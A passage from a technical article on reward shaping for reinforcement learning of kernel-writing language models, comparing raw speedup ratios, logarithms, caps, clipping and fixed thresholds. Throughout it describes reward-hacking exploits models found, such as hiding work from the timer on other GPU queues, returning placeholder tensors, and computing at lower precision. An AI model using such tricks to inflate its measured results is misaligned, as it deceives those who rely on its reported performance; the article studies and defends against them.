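$$R = C\left(1 + \min(s, 3) + p\right), \qquad p = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the kernel is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of the program's GPU time spent in kernels the model wrote. They say that the cap stops rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and that models of this kind seldom achieve real speedups above 3. Their advantage is the reward minus the mean of the *other* samples in the group, which for 16 samples is 16/15 times the mean-centred advantage. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so an uncapped ratio of 100 could have dominated a whole batch. Their system therefore needed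 a cap more than Baronio and colleagues' did.

The term $p$ is meant to prevent what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one of their examples, the model replaced a small summation with its own kernel and left everything else to PyTorch. That kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86% for the model's kernels in a better program.

Rewarding this share might seem to favour slow kernels, since a slower kernel takes up more of the total. Suppose the model's kernels take time $x$, the remaining PyTorch work takes $y$, and the baseline takes $b$. Below the cap, the last two terms of the reward add up to $(b+x)/(x+y)$, and

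$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\frac{b+x}{x+y} = \frac{y-b}{(x+y)^2}$$

This is negative whenever the PyTorch part alone takes less time than the baseline, so a faster kernel still earns more. Above a ratio of 3, however, the speedup term is constant and only $p$ changes, so making the model's kernel faster slightly lowers the reward if any PyTorch work remains. Rewarding the raw ratio would avoid this flaw.

Liu and colleagues also filter the training samples by $p$. They discard samples with $p$ below 0.3, keep those above 0.4, and keep those in between with a probability that rises from 0 to 1. Their measure of success, the share of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, had levelled off after about 100 training steps. Removing samples whose probabilities differed between the sampling and training software made training more stable but did not raise this plateau, whereas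 adding $p$ and the filter raised it substantially. On KernelBench's second level, which contains sequences of operations, their 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it.

The checks also mattered. Liu and colleagues record which kernels a program launches and mark it as incorrect if it launches none of its own. Training stalled after about 50 steps without this check, and exploits fell from about 20% to 3% of their 14-billion-parameter model's outputs once it was added.

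### A protocol for measuring large ratios

The most thorough published account of how to time kernels during training comes from Li and colleagues. They reserve a GPU for each candidate because sharing one made the times vary more, even when it seemed lightly loaded. They randomise the order because whichever program runs second tends to benefit from a warm cache. The 30 minutes of runs yield between tens of thousands and a million ratios, which they process in four steps:

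1. They divide the ratios into seven buckets and average each bucket. If the variance between the seven averages exceeds 0.005, they discard the evaluation.
2. They take the median of the seven averages as the measured speedup.
3. They round to two decimal places in the direction of 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
4. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeat the measurement on another GPU of the same type. They accept the result only if the two differ by less than 10%.

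The median protects against a disturbance that spoils up to three of the seven buckets. The variance limit is the same absolute number for all ratios, so it is much stricter for large ones. It allows a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 6% of a ratio of 1.1 but 0.07% of a ratio of 100. Li and colleagues still saw occasional false speedups after the first six steps, and added the seventh to catch them.

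All this takes a lot of machine time. Measuring the six correct programs in the example group would occupy a GPU for three hours, not counting any second measurement.

Repeating measurements removes random errors, but a program that hides its work from the timer does so in every round and on every GPU. Li and colleagues therefore had to change what they measured to counter exploits. Their timer now waits for all the queues a program has opened. They also check that the output is an ordinary tensor with allocated memory, because some programs had returned a placeholder and computed the result only when the correctness test accessed it. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model examines the code and compares it with the three most similar recorded exploits. They also smooth large rewards, so they don't rely on measurement alone.

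*RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels in working AI software, installs each kernel in a system that serves a language model. A separate process, out of the program's reach, times the service until the final response arrives. Work hidden on another queue still delays the response, so hiding it doesn't reduce the measured time.

Timing the whole service also limits the speedup ratio. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the serving time, even an infinitely fast replacement speeds up the service by a factor of only 1.053. But differences between genuine speedups shrink too. Kernels with speedups of 1.3 and 1.6 would produce overall ratios of 1.012 and 1.019, and timing noise could easily reverse their order.

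Some exploits don't involve a timing fault. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, rejected 14.5% of the submissions in a test with an AI agent. The most common exploit, found in 6.4% of all submissions, was to compute at lower numerical precision than the task required and then convert the result back. Such a program does run faster, so even a perfect timer would not detect the exploit. The repair has to be made in the correctness gate, which must specify how much accuracy a program may give up.

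### A system that refused a bounded score

SOL-ExecBench scores kernels on a bounded scale, and one of the most successful systems on that benchmark declined to use it as a reward. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe a system from Amazon whose kernels ranked first on three of the benchmark's public boards in November 2026. The benchmark's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

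where $T_{\text{limit}}$ is the time that a perfect kernel would take on the hardware. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Qu and colleagues rejected this score as a reward because it flattens out at high speedups. Take a baseline of 10 milliseconds and a hardware limit of 1 millisecond. Going from a ratio of 1 to 2 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.69, but going from 5 to 10, which is just as large a proportional gain and probably much harder to achieve, raises it only from 0.90 to 1.00.

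Their own reward has no upper limit and is the geometric mean of the speedup ratios across one problem's input sizes. By the benchmark's timing, their kernels were 4.40 times as fast as its baseline on average, and one reached a ratio of 1,062.

This success is weak evidence about how to train a model, because the system doesn't train one. Every agent runs Claude Opus 5.5 with fixed weights. The agents write kernels, the system stores the correct ones with their speedups, and a controlling agent chooses which to develop further. Each problem has its own archive, so a ratio of 1,062 on one problem cannot affect the search on another. In reinforcement learning, such a ratio could also distort the advantages, but this system doesn't compute any.

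It does show that a search can correct its measurements as it goes without losing much. On one problem, the fastest early kernel had a speedup of 5.73 and passed the official tests, but rounding errors made it fail on other input sizes. Fixing it cut the speedup to 4.17, and the search continued from the corrected kernel and reached 15.20. On another problem, many kernels timed several variants of themselves on first use and kept the fastest, which Qu and colleagues later banned as an exploit. Removing the timing step cut the speedup from 25.36 to 23.88, and the search soon made up the loss.

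That second problem also shows that an accurate speedup ratio can be a poor guide to which program is worth developing. At a speedup of 9.71, the controller told an agent to rewrite the central computation for newer hardware features, and the first attempt reached only 1.52. Two kernels later, the new design reached 13.97. Of the later kernels, 93% descend from that slow first attempt, including the best one, which reached 27.36.

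Qu and colleagues conclude that the number of reliable measurements per hour limits such a search more than the number of agents does. At one point the agents were queuing for GPUs that were only 13% busy, because each agent kept its GPU reserved while it compiled code. Moving compilation out of the reserved time, along with several other changes, raised the number of kernels evaluated per hour 3.6-fold. They have not tested the conclusion directly by varying the number of agents. If it holds, a protocol that takes 30 minutes per candidate would cause the search to miss discoveries.

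### When only the best program counts

Ordinary training aims for a model that writes good programs on average, but a discovery task needs only one program that beats every known solution. A model that fails 99 times and sets a record once has succeeded at that task, so some researchers argue that the rare best sample should dominate the update.

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, developed an early method of this kind for finding formulas that fit a set of data. Instead of the average reward, their risk-seeking policy gradient maximises the average reward among the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples:

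$$J_{\text{risk}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \ge R_\varepsilon\right]$$

Here $R_\varepsilon$ is the minimum reward a sample needs to be in that fraction. The algorithm ignores every sample below the threshold and gives each one above it an advantage of $R - R_\varepsilon$. On 12 standard test problems with 100 runs each, this method recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the standard policy gradient. On one problem studied in more detail, the standard gradient ended with a higher average reward, but the best formula came from the risk-seeking one.

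Petersen and colleagues, however, passed the fitting error through a function that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They also added random noise to the reward on one problem and found that recovery remained stable, but the noise was symmetric and had no extreme values comparable to a false ratio of 100.

A related approach replaces the sharp threshold with an exponential. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem while it tries to solve it. They maximise the entropic objective

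$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

which gives sample $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{mean}_j\left(e^{\beta r_j}\right)} - 1$$

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The number $\beta$ controls how much the best samples count. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this family of objectives approaches the ordinary average reward as $\beta$ goes to zero and the maximum reward as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Large values can make training unstable. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, point out that existing policy-gradient methods for such objectives have noisy and numerically unstable updates.

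Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose $\beta$ separately for each group. They raise it until the exponential weights have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\ln 2$ from equal weights. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the samples would produce the same divergence.

They tested the method on a GPU programming competition for TriMul, a step in protein-structure prediction. The reward was proportional to the inverse of the running time, and therefore to the raw speedup. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 512 kernels at each of 50 training steps, many of them starting from an earlier kernel in an archive. The best kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry, and 2,198 compared with 4,531 on an A100. In a second competition, the method did not beat the best human entries.

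A set of comparison runs on TriMul, timed with their own software, separates the effect of the objective from that of the archive:

| Training objective | Starts from earlier kernels | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, $\beta$ chosen per group | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, $\beta$ fixed at 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, $\beta$ chosen per group | No | 5,274 |
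| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

With the archive, training on the average reward was barely better than not training, while the entropic objective's best time was 39% shorter than the average reward's. Without the archive, the choice of objective made little difference. These are single runs, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

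Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, also found little benefit in training for a few steps on the average speedup. On five KernelBench tasks, a single sample from the starting model was correct and faster than the baseline 53% of the time. After one to five GRPO steps, the rate for the best version of the model was 31%. Barnes attributes this to training that concentrated on mediocre kernels found early, when the best kernels were among those to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and recommends sampling more and training less.

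Later results on TriMul support that lesson as much as they support the entropic objective. *K-Search* (2026) reached 1,030 microseconds on an H100 with 300 rounds of search, first using GPT-5.2 and then Gemini 3 Pro. *EurekAgent* (2026) found an A100 kernel about 10.8% faster than the one from Yuksekgonul and colleagues when both were timed on the same GPU in shuffled order.

Even with a faultless timer, the margins between such records depend on the software that runs them. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) timed two of the H100 kernels with different versions of Triton, the language they are written in. With version 3.3.1, the K-Search kernel took 1,131 microseconds and the one from Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 1,262. With version 3.6.0, the times were 1,154 and 1,164, which cut K-Search's lead from 10% to 1%.

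### An exploit under a best-sample objective

An objective that favours the highest-reward samples will favour an exploit when the exploit is among them. Suppose the method of Petersen and colleagues trains on the best quarter of the example group, which contains the exploit and the 1.6 program, and uses the lower of their two rewards as the threshold. The exploit then gets an advantage of 98.4, and every other program gets zero. In the honest version of the group, the 1.6 program would have an advantage of 0.3.

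The entropic objective with $\beta$ chosen per group is less extreme. The table gives the advantages it assigns in the example group and in the version where an honest program scoring 1.2 replaces the exploit. Each advantage compares a sample's weight with the mean weight of the other samples, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' implementation.

| Program | Advantage with the exploit | Advantage with an honest 1.2 instead |
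|---|---|---|
| Each failure | −0.61 | −0.99 |
| 1.0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1.3 | −0.60 | +0.45 |
| 1.6 | −0.60 | +7.1 |
| Eighth program | +10.8 (exploit) | −0.07 (honest) |

The right-hand column shows that the objective suits discovery because it gives almost all of the positive weight to the fastest program, whereas GRPO gave that program an advantage of only +1.30. When the exploit is present, the fastest legitimate program again gets almost the same advantage as a failure. The exploit's advantage is about four times what GRPO would give it, and it accounts for 98% of the group's squared advantages, compared with about 88% under GRPO.

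Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their rule for choosing $\beta$ stops a handful of outliers from dominating the update, but a single outlier can still dominate its group. In a group of 64, the size they used, one extreme exploit would get an advantage of about 28, compared with GRPO's limit of 7.94. The rule does make the outlier's size almost irrelevant, because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged, as in GRPO.

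The archive keeps the kernels with the highest rewards, and new attempts are more likely to start from them, so an exploit would also become the starting point for later programs. A timing error that made a kernel look faster than it is would persist in the same way, whereas in ordinary training it would stay in the data for only one batch.

The risk is acceptable in discovery because people can inspect the result. A run costs about 500 dollars and delivers one kernel. The organisers of the TriMul competition reviewed the winning kernel and judged that it used the same strategy as the best human entries but executed it better. They noted that it stored intermediate values at lower precision, which the task's tolerances allowed but which might cause numerical problems in full workloads. An exploit found in such a review wastes one run. When the product is a model that will write thousands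 of programs for other people, the exploit has already changed the weights, and there is no single program to inspect.

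## The case for logarithms and caps

Better tests and timers stop known exploits, but an exploit that nobody anticipated can change a model's weights before anyone notices it. This is the main argument for a reward transform, a function applied to the speedup ratio before it is used in training. A transform reduces the effect of every extreme ratio, whatever its cause. The two simplest transforms are the logarithm, which compresses large ratios, and the cap, which replaces any ratio above a limit with the limit itself.

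### Equal steps for equal ratios

With the natural logarithm, the reward for a correct program is $r = \ln s$. A program that matches the baseline earns 0, one that is twice as fast earns 0.69, and one that is half as fast earns −0.69. Every further doubling adds another 0.69, whether the ratio goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100, so a ratio of 100 earns only 4.6. The value of a saved millisecond also grows more slowly:

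$$\frac{dr}{dT_{\text{new}}} = -\frac{1}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

With a baseline of 10 milliseconds, cutting a program's runtime from 0.2 to 0.1 milliseconds adds 50 to the raw speedup ratio but 0.69 to its natural logarithm. Among correct programs, maximising the average logarithm also maximises the geometric mean speedup.

Work on compilers often uses the logarithm for a different reason. *Pearl* (2025) trains an agent that applies code transformations one after another, so the final speedup is the product of the speedups from each step. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (2024) uses the logarithm for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to a language model that writes a whole program and receives one reward. But *Pearl* also uses the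 logarithm to scale down high values that would otherwise add variance and destabilise training, and this second reason does apply.

The table shows GRPO's advantages for the example group under the raw ratio and three transforms. The last column uses the fraction of the baseline's time that a program saves, $1 - 1/s$. A failed program has no speedup, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic reward needs a separate score for failures. The table uses −1, which gives the same advantages as a reward of $1 + \ln s$ for correct programs and 0 for failures, the form that *DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses with GRPO.

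| Program | Raw ratio | Logarithm, failures −1 | Ratio capped at 3 | Time saved, failures −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure | −0.40 | −0.85 | −1.25 | −1.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| 1.3 | −0.36 | −0.09 | +0.21 | +0.45 |
| 1.6 | −0.35 | +0.03 | +0.55 | +0.68 |
| Exploit | +2.65 | +2.52 | +2.12 | +1.66 |

The logarithm barely reduces the exploit's advantage, but it restores some of the contrast between the other programs. The gap between the 1.6 program and a failure rises from 0.05 to 0.88. If a legitimate program with a ratio of 1.2 replaced the exploit, the gap would be 2.81.

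The logarithm also has no upper limit. With it, the program with a ratio of 1.6 falls below the group's mean once the exploit's ratio passes about 154, compared with 6.9 when the reward is the raw ratio. When the exploit's ratio is 10,000, that program's advantage under the logarithm is −0.17.

The improvement is larger for mean-centred advantages, where one exploit can dominate a batch. In the batch of 128 tasks described earlier, the group with the exploit contributes 97% of the squared advantages under the raw ratio, about 7% under the logarithm and 2% under the cap.

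The logarithm also helps with tasks that have slow baselines. *RLPF* argues that raw performance is an unstable reward for general code because tasks differ in running time and room for improvement. If a task's baseline is ten times slower, the logarithmic reward of every correct program rises by 2.3, which widens the gap between correct programs and failures but leaves the differences between correct programs unchanged. With mean-centred advantages, such a task has about 8 times the weight of an ordinary one, compared with 100 times without the logarithm.

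### What a failure should earn

The score for failures decides how slow a correct program can be before it earns less than one that doesn't work. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the speedup and failures score −1, this happens when the speedup falls below 0.37. A correct program 100 times slower than the baseline earns −4.6, so an update can favour broken programs over slow ones. Chambon and colleagues warn of a related problem in one family of bounded rewards, where a correct but slow program can score the same as a failure.

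A very slow program can distort a group just as an exploit does. In *CUDA-L1*, Li and colleagues count a kernel as executable if it finishes within 1,000 times the baseline's running time. They don't use a logarithmic reward, but if they did, a correct kernel at that limit would earn −6.9. If that kernel replaced the exploit in the example group, the two failures would get an advantage of +0.01, so the update would make failing the tests slightly more likely. A time limit with a fixed penalty, which the MLIR environment uses, prevents this if the limit is tight enough. A floor on the logarithmic reward would also work.

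Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, score failures lower. Their system, KernelPro, gives a correct kernel with speedup $s$ a reward of $\ln s$, a kernel with wrong output −2, and one that crashes or doesn't compile −3. They say the gap keeps almost-correct kernels from outranking correct ones. This is true unless the correct kernel is more than 7.4 times slower than the baseline, in which case it is of little use.

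In GRPO, a lower failure score would strengthen the incentive for correctness but weaken the incentive for speed. Scoring failures at −3 instead of −1 in the example group widens the gap in advantage between the 1.6 program and a failure from 0.88 to 1.56. But the gap between the 1.6 program and the 0.9 program shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26, because the lower failure scores increase the standard deviation.

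KernelPro doesn't face this trade-off because its reward guides a tree search and not a gradient. Each node in the tree is a finished kernel, and the language model's weights stay fixed. To decide which kernel to develop next, the system compares branches by

$$\bar r + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the branch's average reward, $N$ is the number of visits to it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has neglected. Suppose a branch contains four kernels that match the baseline and one measured at 100. Its average is 20.8 in raw ratios and 0.92 in logarithms. A branch with five of its parent's fifty visits gets a bonus of 1.25, which can compete with 0.92 but not with 20.8.

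Gai and colleagues also defend the logarithm because doubling the speed of a well-optimised kernel is arguably harder than making a poor one 50 times faster. That argument compares different problems, but KernelPro searches each problem separately, so it applies better to training one model on many tasks. KernelPro reached geometric mean speedups of 2.42, 4.69 and 5.30 on the three levels of KernelBench. But its ablations tested the search method, the profiling tools and the memory, so they don't show how much the logarithm contributed.

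### A direct comparison of logarithms and powers

Guo and colleagues compared the logarithm of the speedup ratio with four powers of the ratio, $s^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the raw ratio. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to translate single PyTorch operations into Triton. The "faster rate" in the table is the share of tasks on which the model's kernel was correct and ran faster than PyTorch.

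| Speed reward | Correct | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 32.0% | 3.1% |
| $s^{0.75}$ | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| $s^{0.5}$ | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| $s^{0.25}$ | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| $\ln s$ | 42.3% | 18.6% |

The logarithm did best on both measures, beating the raw ratio by a large margin. Its lead over $s^{0.25}$ is smaller and less certain, because Guo and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs.

The result is weak evidence that the logarithm protects against extreme speedups, because the training method was neither PPO nor GRPO. It was DRPO, which handles correct and incorrect programs in separate terms and so needs no speed score for failures. Each correct program gets the weight

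$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

where the sum runs over the correct programs for the same task. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in their main runs. With that value and a logarithmic reward, the weight is proportional to $s^{10}$. In the example group, the exploit would take practically all the weight, and the honest programs would have almost no influence on what the model learns from correct code.

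The logarithm's compression of large speedup ratios can't explain its lead over $s^{0.25}$ either, unless the model produced ratios in the hundreds. Making a program 1% faster adds about 0.01 to the logarithm at any speed and about $0.0025\,s^{0.25}$ to the power, which is less for every ratio below 256. The logarithm was therefore the steeper reward over the ordinary range of speedups.

The logarithm may instead have helped with slow programs. The best version of the model wrote correct kernels on 42.3% of tasks and beat PyTorch on only 18.6%, so most of its correct kernels were no faster. Raising the speedup ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 adds as much to the logarithm as raising it from 1 to 2, but only a fifth as much to the raw ratio. A model whose correct kernels are mostly slow therefore gets a stronger signal from the logarithm. Guo and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the benefit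 would matter less for a stronger model.

### Caps and the fraction of time saved

A cap replaces the speedup ratio $s$ with $\min(s, c)$, where $c$ is a fixed limit. *Dr. Kernel* uses $c = 3$. With that cap, the program in the example group with a speedup of 1.6 gets an advantage of +0.55 and a failed program gets −1.25, so the update still clearly rewards good programs when the group contains an exploit. A cap also lets failures keep a score of 0, which is lower than the score of any correct program.

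A cap gives the same reward to every ratio above the limit, which is a particular problem when a task has a slow baseline. If the baseline in the honest version of the example group were ten times slower, the correct programs would have ratios from 9 to 16. With a cap at 3, they would all earn 3, and the model would learn nothing about speed from that task. A fixed cap therefore works well only if the baselines are of similar quality. Replacing weak reference programs with compiled ones, or setting the cap separately for each task, would reduce the problem.

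The fraction of time saved is a smoother alternative that needs no choice of limit:

$$1 - \frac{1}{s} = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

A ratio of 2 earns 0.5, a ratio of 4 earns 0.75, and no program can earn more than 1. Every millisecond saved on a task is worth the same amount. Of the four rewards in the table, this one gives the exploit the smallest advantage and the 1.6 program the largest.

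However, this reward has no lower limit. A program 100 times slower than the baseline earns −99, so the reward needs a floor or a strict time limit to prevent very slow programs from producing extreme values, as very fast ones do under the raw ratio. The reward also flattens out quickly. Raising the speedup from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds 0.1. With a baseline ten times slower, the reward differences between correct programs shrink to a tenth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not restore them, because the standard deviation would mostly reflect the gap between correct programs and failures.

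Researchers who trained agents to play Atari games faced the same trade-off. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 so that they could use the same training settings for 49 games with very different score scales. As a result, the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth at least 200 both counted as 1, so the agent had no reason to prefer ghosts to pellets.

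Later agents stopped clipping rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network learns to predict, using running estimates of their mean and spread. Pohlen and colleagues (2018) compressed those values with a function close to a square root. Both methods preserve the difference in reward between a pellet and a ghost. Atari scores are accurate, so clipping them removed only real information. A measured speedup of 100, however, may be false, and rescaling by mean and spread offers little protection against one false value.

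### A squared logarithm with a cap

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, combine a logarithm with a cap. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and a speed bonus of

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right) \quad \text{for } s \ge 1$$

| Speedup ratio | Bonus |
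|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.007 |
| 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 4 or more | 1.5 |

The formula can apply only at ratios of 1 or more, because the square of a negative logarithm is positive and would reward slow kernels. Squaring also means that each doubling of speed no longer adds the same amount. The first adds 0.375 and the second adds 1.125. The bonus is almost flat near the baseline, so timing errors of a few percent have almost no effect. But a real gain of 10% earns only 0.007, less than a two-hundredth of the maximum bonus, which gives the model little reason to pursue small improvements.

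The cap takes effect at a ratio of 4. Liu and colleagues describe it as a conservative guard against noisy ratios above 15 and say typical speedups during training stay well below it. Their examples suggest that it also limits the reward for good kernels. Of five kernels the model corrected over several attempts, four ended with speedups above 4. One ran 5.18 times as fast as the baseline and another 9.13 times, and both earned the maximum total reward of 2.9.

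The sensitivity of training to the cap is rated "Low", but only in a qualitative table, without results for other caps. On a benchmark of 184 Triton kernels, reinforcement learning raised the share that the model got right within three attempts from 10.3% to 33.2%, and its average speedup from 1.19× to 1.46×. There was no comparison run without the speed bonus, so it's unclear how much the bonus contributed.

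Liu and colleagues also drop the division by the standard deviation, partly because of groups in which every program gets the same reward. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of 6%, all eight programs in a group fail about 61% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the group. Partial credit for compiling makes such groups rarer. Dropping the division can't help with them, because every reward already equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero.

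Their second reason, that the division magnifies tiny differences between almost equal rewards, is stronger. They say that training collapsed with the division and recovered without it. Yet in their sensitivity table, the collapse appears as advantages of about $10^{-8}$ with the division, compared with about 0.5 without it. Magnifying differences would make advantages larger, not smaller. The division can leave advantages that small only if the rewards are practically identical, but then the mean-centred advantages would also be close to zero, not 0.5. The recovery is useful evidence, but the explanation for it is incomplete.

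Without division by the group's standard deviation, the square-root bound on the advantage no longer applies, so the cap has to limit it instead. Each attempt earns between 0 and 2.9, so its mean-centred advantage in a group of eight can't exceed 2.54. With an uncapped ratio of 100, the exploit's advantage was +86.8.

### Clipping a standardised reward

Li and colleagues smooth large rewards in *CUDA-L1* by standardising them first and then clipping the result:

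$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1.5,\,1.5\right)$$

GRPO then normalises the smoothed rewards within each group. The effect depends on which rewards are used to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Li and colleagues define them only as the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution", which could mean the group's rewards or a larger collection.

If the smoothing uses the group's own statistics, it achieves almost nothing. In the example group, clipping reduces the exploit's standardised reward from 2.65 to 1.5, but the other seven rewards still lie between −0.40 and −0.35. GRPO then normalises the rewards again, which gives the exploit an advantage of +2.64. The gap between the 1.6 program and a failure rises only from 0.05 to 0.08.

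The clip works as a real cap when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a wider distribution. The table shows two options, one that takes them from honest groups only and one that takes them from the whole batch of 128 tasks, including the one exploit.

| Source of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | Effective cap on the ratio | Exploit | 1.6 program | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | none after renormalising | +2.64 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
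| Honest groups only | 1.7 | +1.28 | +1.09 | −1.55 |
| Whole batch with one exploit | 5.7 | +2.51 | +0.09 | −0.86 |

Statistics from groups without exploits give excellent protection, but collecting them requires removing the exploits first. A single exploit among 1,024 programs raises the effective cap from 1.7 to 5.7, and more exploits would raise it further. Exploits don't raise a cap that is set in advance as a speedup ratio.

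Li and colleagues justify the limit of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement. But the limit in their formula is in standard deviations, so it would match a 1.5-fold speedup only by coincidence.

Extreme speedups can also influence their training through the prompts. *CUDA-L1* shows the model two earlier kernels with their scores, taken from different score ranges, and chooses each range with a probability proportional to

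$$\exp\left(\frac{\bar s_i - \mu_s}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the range's average score, $\mu_s$ is the mean over all ranges, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Li and colleagues say that subtracting $\mu_s$ stops large scores from dominating. In fact the subtraction has no effect, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. If the stored scores are unsmoothed speedups and $\tau$ is around 1, an undetected exploit measured at 100 would appear in nearly every prompt for its task. Smoothing the rewards in the gradient would not prevent that.

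### Clipping the advantage

It is also possible to leave the reward alone and limit the advantage, which PPO's usual clipping of the probability ratio $\rho_t$ leaves unchanged.

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, clip the product of the two. Their method, ACPO, maximises the average of

$$\text{clip}\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha\right)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 2 or 3. Outside that range the clipped value is constant, so its gradient is zero. A token with a product of 10 therefore has no influence at all, instead of the influence of a token at the limit. To keep the sample but reduce its weight, an implementation would have to clip $\hat A_t$ first and then multiply by $\rho_t$.

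In PPO, this works well when an exploit first appears. With unscaled advantages and $\alpha = 3$, ACPO discards the exploit's advantage of +99.1 because it is outside the range, while the 1.6 program keeps its +0.71 and a failure its −0.89. But the critic still trains on the reward of 100. If its prediction rises to 13.24, the legitimate programs and failures in the next batch have advantages between −11.6 and −13.2. ACPO discards those too. This is better than teaching the model to avoid good programs, but the model learns nothing from the task until the critic's prediction comes back down.

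In GRPO, the clip on advantages acts only after the exploit has raised the group's mean and standard deviation. A limit of 3 has no effect on the first step, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. A limit of 2 removes the exploit but leaves every other program with an advantage between −0.40 and −0.35, so the update makes good programs and failures less likely by almost the same amount. Capping the reward before normalisation avoids this.

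Huang and colleagues tested ACPO on mathematics problems with four models. It raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 over GRPO. The GRPO results provide no evidence about extreme rewards, because each run's limit was higher than any advantage its group size allows. Those runs used groups of four with a limit of 2, or groups of eight with a limit of 3, so the clip could act only after the probability ratio had moved away from 1.

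Clipping the advantage also doesn't distinguish a breakthrough from an exploit. If a genuine sevenfold speedup replaced the exploit, it would have an advantage of 2.56, and ACPO with a limit of 2 would discard it.

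## The case for fixed speed thresholds

With a logarithmic reward, or a capped reward below its cap, a faster measurement always earns a higher reward, so measurement errors still affect the update. A milestone reward has only a few levels, each earned by passing a speed threshold, and differences in speed between thresholds don't change the reward.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) adopted a reward with fixed speed thresholds in *CUDA Agent* after finding two faults in the raw speedup ratio. The ratio is prone to outliers, and it favours easy kernels because tasks vary widely in difficulty. The paper doesn't report how often outliers occurred.

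Their reward compares each kernel with two baselines: PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs operations one by one, and PyTorch's compiler, which optimises the whole program before running it.

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel fails the tests} \\ 3 & \text{if it saves over 5\% of both baselines' times} \\ 2 & \text{if it saves over 5\% of ordinary mode's time only} \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct but does neither} \end{cases}$$

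A saving of 5% corresponds to a speedup ratio of 1.053. The table applies this reward to the example group, assuming the compiler is 1.2 times as fast as ordinary mode.

| Program | Ratio to ordinary mode | Ratio to compiler | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure | none | none | −1 | −1.51 |
| Slightly slow | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Level | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Slightly fast | 1.1 | 0.92 | 2 | +0.40 |
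| Faster | 1.3 | 1.08 | 3 | +1.03 |
| Fastest | 1.6 | 1.33 | 3 | +1.03 |
| Exploit | 100 | 83 | 3 | +1.03 |

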